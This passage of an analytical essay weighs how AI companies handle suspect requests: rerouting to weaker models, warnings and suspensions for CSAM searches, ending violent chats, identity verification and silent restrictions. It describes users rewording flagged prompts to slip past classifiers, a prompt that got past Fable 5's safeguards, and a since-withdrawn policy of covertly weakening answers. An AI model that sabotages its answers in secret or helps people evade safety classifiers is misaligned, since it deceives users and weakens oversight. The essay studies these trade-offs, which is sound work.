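Another part of the October plan gives users a reason to be less candid. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain signs of possible violence. Somebody who admits to a violent thought on Monday could get a vaguer answer about chemicals on Thursday. Extra caution with such a person is easy to defend, but users who notice the connection may share their darker thoughts only from a second account, as people already do with other things they don't want on record.

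### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company can also answer a suspicious request with a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, handled those requests instead, and Claude told the user each time. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, including some harmless ones. Later Fable models work similarly, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same design for a narrower set of requests.

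Users gain more by disguising a request when the weaker model's answer is much worse than Fable's. If Fable's answer is worth 10 to a user and the weaker model's is worth 9, rewording gains 1 and most people won't bother. If only Fable can do the job and the weaker answer is worth 2, rewording gains 8. People who need the strongest abilities therefore gain the most from disguise. They include the attackers Anthropic wants to stop and professional biologists, whom Anthropic advises not to rely on Fable for research.

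Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users who want to return to Fable that "editing your previous message before retrying often helps". Otherwise, the original message stays in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation, and they can edit it and try again. This lets honest users correct a misunderstanding, but it also lets dishonest users test ways to disguise their intent.

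Some features make such testing harder. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the typed message, so the user may be unable to tell what caused a block. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), a 500-token prompt would cost half a cent. That won't deter a person trying ten versions, but a program trying a million would cost its operator $5,000. Honest users are also charged when their requests are wrongly flagged, although Anthropic charges only in the categories where it says these errors are rarest.

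Anthropic also makes small disguises less useful by blocking many requests that it considers probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the prompt had got past the safety margin without reaching the dangerous abilities that the margin protects. The margin works whatever the user's intentions are, but honest people don't get answers to the harmless requests it blocks.

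In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting requests to Codex, its coding agent, from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when they showed signs of suspicious cyber activity. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags, until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. Vaughan also cites dozens of developer reports of false positives.

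### How users reacted to ChatGPT's router

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moved sensitive and emotional messages to a model meant to handle them with more care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented such routing as a safeguard for acute distress, a much narrower category.

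Many subscribers were angry. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, but that many experts and users welcomed the change.

These reports describe anger but don't measure whether people changed what they wrote. A subscriber who wanted to stay with a favourite model could easily have left out a remark about feeling hopeless, which would have defeated the router's purpose. People could also have kept writing as before and complained online.

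OpenAI could use its own logs to test whether rerouting teaches users to leave out their feelings. If its router scores each message and switches models above a cut-off, messages just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly identical except for the switch. A difference in what users type next would then probably be an effect of the rerouting. Researchers would still need to compare later conversations, because someone who has learned to leave out their feelings may do so from the first message.

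### A warning and a day's suspension

OpenAI's rule for child sexual abuse material used to start with the most severe penalties. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company immediately banned accounts that uploaded or requested such material and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. It also acknowledges that some people banned for illegal activity tried to return with new accounts.

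In November 2026 OpenAI added a ladder for people who try to find this material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes the steps:

1. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the user to help.
2. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, apart from specialist support.
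3. Further violations may bring longer suspensions, and eventually a closed account or a report to the authorities.

The first two steps happen together. The legal duty to report such material still applies, so an uploaded image should lead to a report even if the user's first penalty is mild.

A short suspension gives people less reason to open a new account than a ban does. Suppose a user counts the effort of opening one as a loss of 5, a day without ChatGPT as 1, a month as 10 and a permanent ban as 50. That user would wait out a one-day suspension but open a new account if later suspended for a month. If the first penalty were a permanent ban, the user would open one straight away. Starting with a short suspension therefore gives OpenAI another chance to see what the person does on an account whose history it knows. It also gives the person a day to think, and a reason to use the support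 before the penalties grow.

A serious offender might also use the first warning to learn what ChatGPT notices. This is the best objection to starting with a warning, and it is especially strong when a child may be in danger. A defender of escalating penalties could reply that the offender would learn the same thing from an immediate ban, which offers less help.

OpenAI developed its approach with specialists including Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs the helpline that a chatbot promoted on Pornhub. The evidence behind the approach therefore comes largely from pornography and search sites. Someone who stops searching after a warning on one of those sites has to find another site to continue, whereas a ChatGPT user can rephrase the request when the suspension ends. OpenAI announced the approach on 16 November, so there has been very little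 time to learn whether it works.

Any ladder of responses would work better with fewer false alarms. OpenAI estimates that a new image classifier flags 48 per cent fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, and the number of innocent images flagged would fall from 700 to about 220. This estimate covers only images, however, and the detector that triggers warnings may have to classify text.

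A wrong flag would be particularly harmful to someone describing their own abuse, who might never tell anyone again after getting a warning meant for offenders. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance on how to respond when people disclose abuse to an AI system. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. This could make it harder for offenders to move to another service unnoticed.

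### Ending chats about violence

For violence, OpenAI's October plan adds a step between refusing a request and suspending an account. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for suspensions.

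OpenAI's plan differs from Canada's bill, which would end a chat as soon as a user expressed an intention to kill. A fixation builds over many messages, so the user can't easily identify one sentence to avoid, though someone who loses three chats will still work out which subject gets a chat ended.

The strongest reason to end such a chat is that stopping a long conversation that is feeding an obsession may reduce the danger, even if the person then hides their intent and never mentions violence to ChatGPT again.

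But OpenAI's reviewers also need to see the conversation to judge how dangerous the person is. Somebody who has written twenty angry messages about a former employer may be venting, but the twenty-first might mention a gun or a date. If ChatGPT ended the chat at message twenty, the reviewers and the police would have less evidence. Ending the chat may also send a lonely person to a service that doesn't look for warning signs. The plan has not been in use long enough to show how often either happens.

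### Checking who is asking

Verified access rewards honesty that a company can check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme in which security professionals prove their identity and companies can request access for a whole team. In a later version for GPT-5.5, approved defenders got fewer classifier refusals on work such as malware analysis, but OpenAI still blocked help with stealing passwords or hiding inside a network.

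Anthropic gave selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. It planned similar access for a small number of biologists. Security professionals who run into blocks on the Opus models can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

Verification can be worthwhile for honest users but not for attackers. Suppose full access is worth 10, ordinary access is worth 4 and the check takes effort worth 1. An honest professional gets 9 by verifying, compared with 4 otherwise. Suppose an attacker who registers under a real name also has a 20 per cent chance of being traced and punished, with a loss of 50. The attacker's expected value from verifying is 10 − 1 − (0.2 × 50) = −1, so ordinary access is better. Verification also helps distinguish honest users from people who invent stories about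 competitions and coursework.

The example no longer works if the attacker can use another person's identity. If somebody sells access to a verified account for 3, the attacker gets 7 and risks little. Thieves already sell stolen access to ordinary AI accounts, and a verified one should sell for more. An attacker could also submit forged documents, pay a real professional to pass on requests, or be a professional who has turned to crime. An identity check only establishes who somebody is, so companies still have to look at what verified users do.

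Some technical measures make borrowed access less useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers to list in advance the network addresses their requests will come from, so a stolen password alone should not be enough. OpenAI may also suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Both measures fit Sanchirico's preferred remedy.

Verification also leaves people out. Students and hobbyists may have no employer to vouch for them, and others may not want to give an AI company their identity documents. OpenAI conceded that its scheme may not suit everyone. Access can also depend on nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Fable 5 returned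 worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned first to some American organisations.

People who don't verify may also face more suspicion. In the earlier example, 1,000 people claimed to be in a hacking competition and five of them were hackers. If 700 of the honest contestants verify, the unverified group consists of the other 295 and all five hackers. One in 60 people in that group is a hacker, up from one in 200. A company would have reason to treat the whole group more strictly, including its honest beginners.

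### Telling users what triggered a response

Anthropic tried both announced and silent restrictions on Claude Fable 5. It notified users of restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When users asked about building advanced AI models, it made Claude's answers less effective without telling them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic described the silent policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

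Critics attacked the policy within hours of the release. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 and make the switch visible to users.

Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, makes a good case for secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. An invisible one can be narrower and wrongly affect fewer people. Elsewhere, Anthropic blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, so that people who find the edge of what is blocked gain little, and secrecy can spare some honest users from such blocks.

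But hidden restrictions also harm users whose answers are never deliberately weakened. Suppose Fable gives a poor answer to 2 per cent of requests for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic deliberately weakens another 0.03 per cent. Only about one poor answer in 70 is deliberate, but a user who knows about the policy can't tell which one, and may begin to distrust them all. The rule was aimed at skilled AI developers, who could also compare Fable's answers with another model's, so they might soon have discovered the weakening.

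Under silent monitoring, the user still gets a normal answer or refusal while staff study the account. This preserves evidence of the user's intent, as when Google learned from Gemini conversations whom one hacking group planned to target. But it also lets some harm continue, and a company that watched an account for a month before an attack would have to explain why it hadn't acted sooner. Users who discover the monitoring may feel betrayed and say less. A company can partly avoid this by announcing that it monitors accounts without revealing what triggers a review. Anthropic did something similar when it told customers of its Mythos-class models that it would keep all their traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

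Much of the argument about notices rests on analogy. Researchers have measured how chatbot users react to refusals and how they rate explanations, but the evidence that explanations help people follow the rules comes mainly from Reddit, and the evidence that monitoring makes people hold back comes from schools and government surveillance. Anthropic gave a reason in its statement about probing, but no figures. A company could test this by randomly giving flagged users no reason, a broad category or the exact passage that set off the classifier. It would need a second detector, unknown to those users, to count how many tried the same misuse again in different words.

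Until somebody runs such a test, naming the category but not the passage seems a sensible compromise. A biologist who learns that a biology classifier stepped in can apply for access or report a mistake, while an attacker learns only that the company watches for dangerous biology, which is already well known. Verified access also can't work properly without any notice. Some early users of GPT-5.3-Codex were rerouted before OpenAI had added notices to all its products, according to the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. An honest developer who didn't know about the switch had no reason to verify their identity, and might have concluded that the new model was bad.
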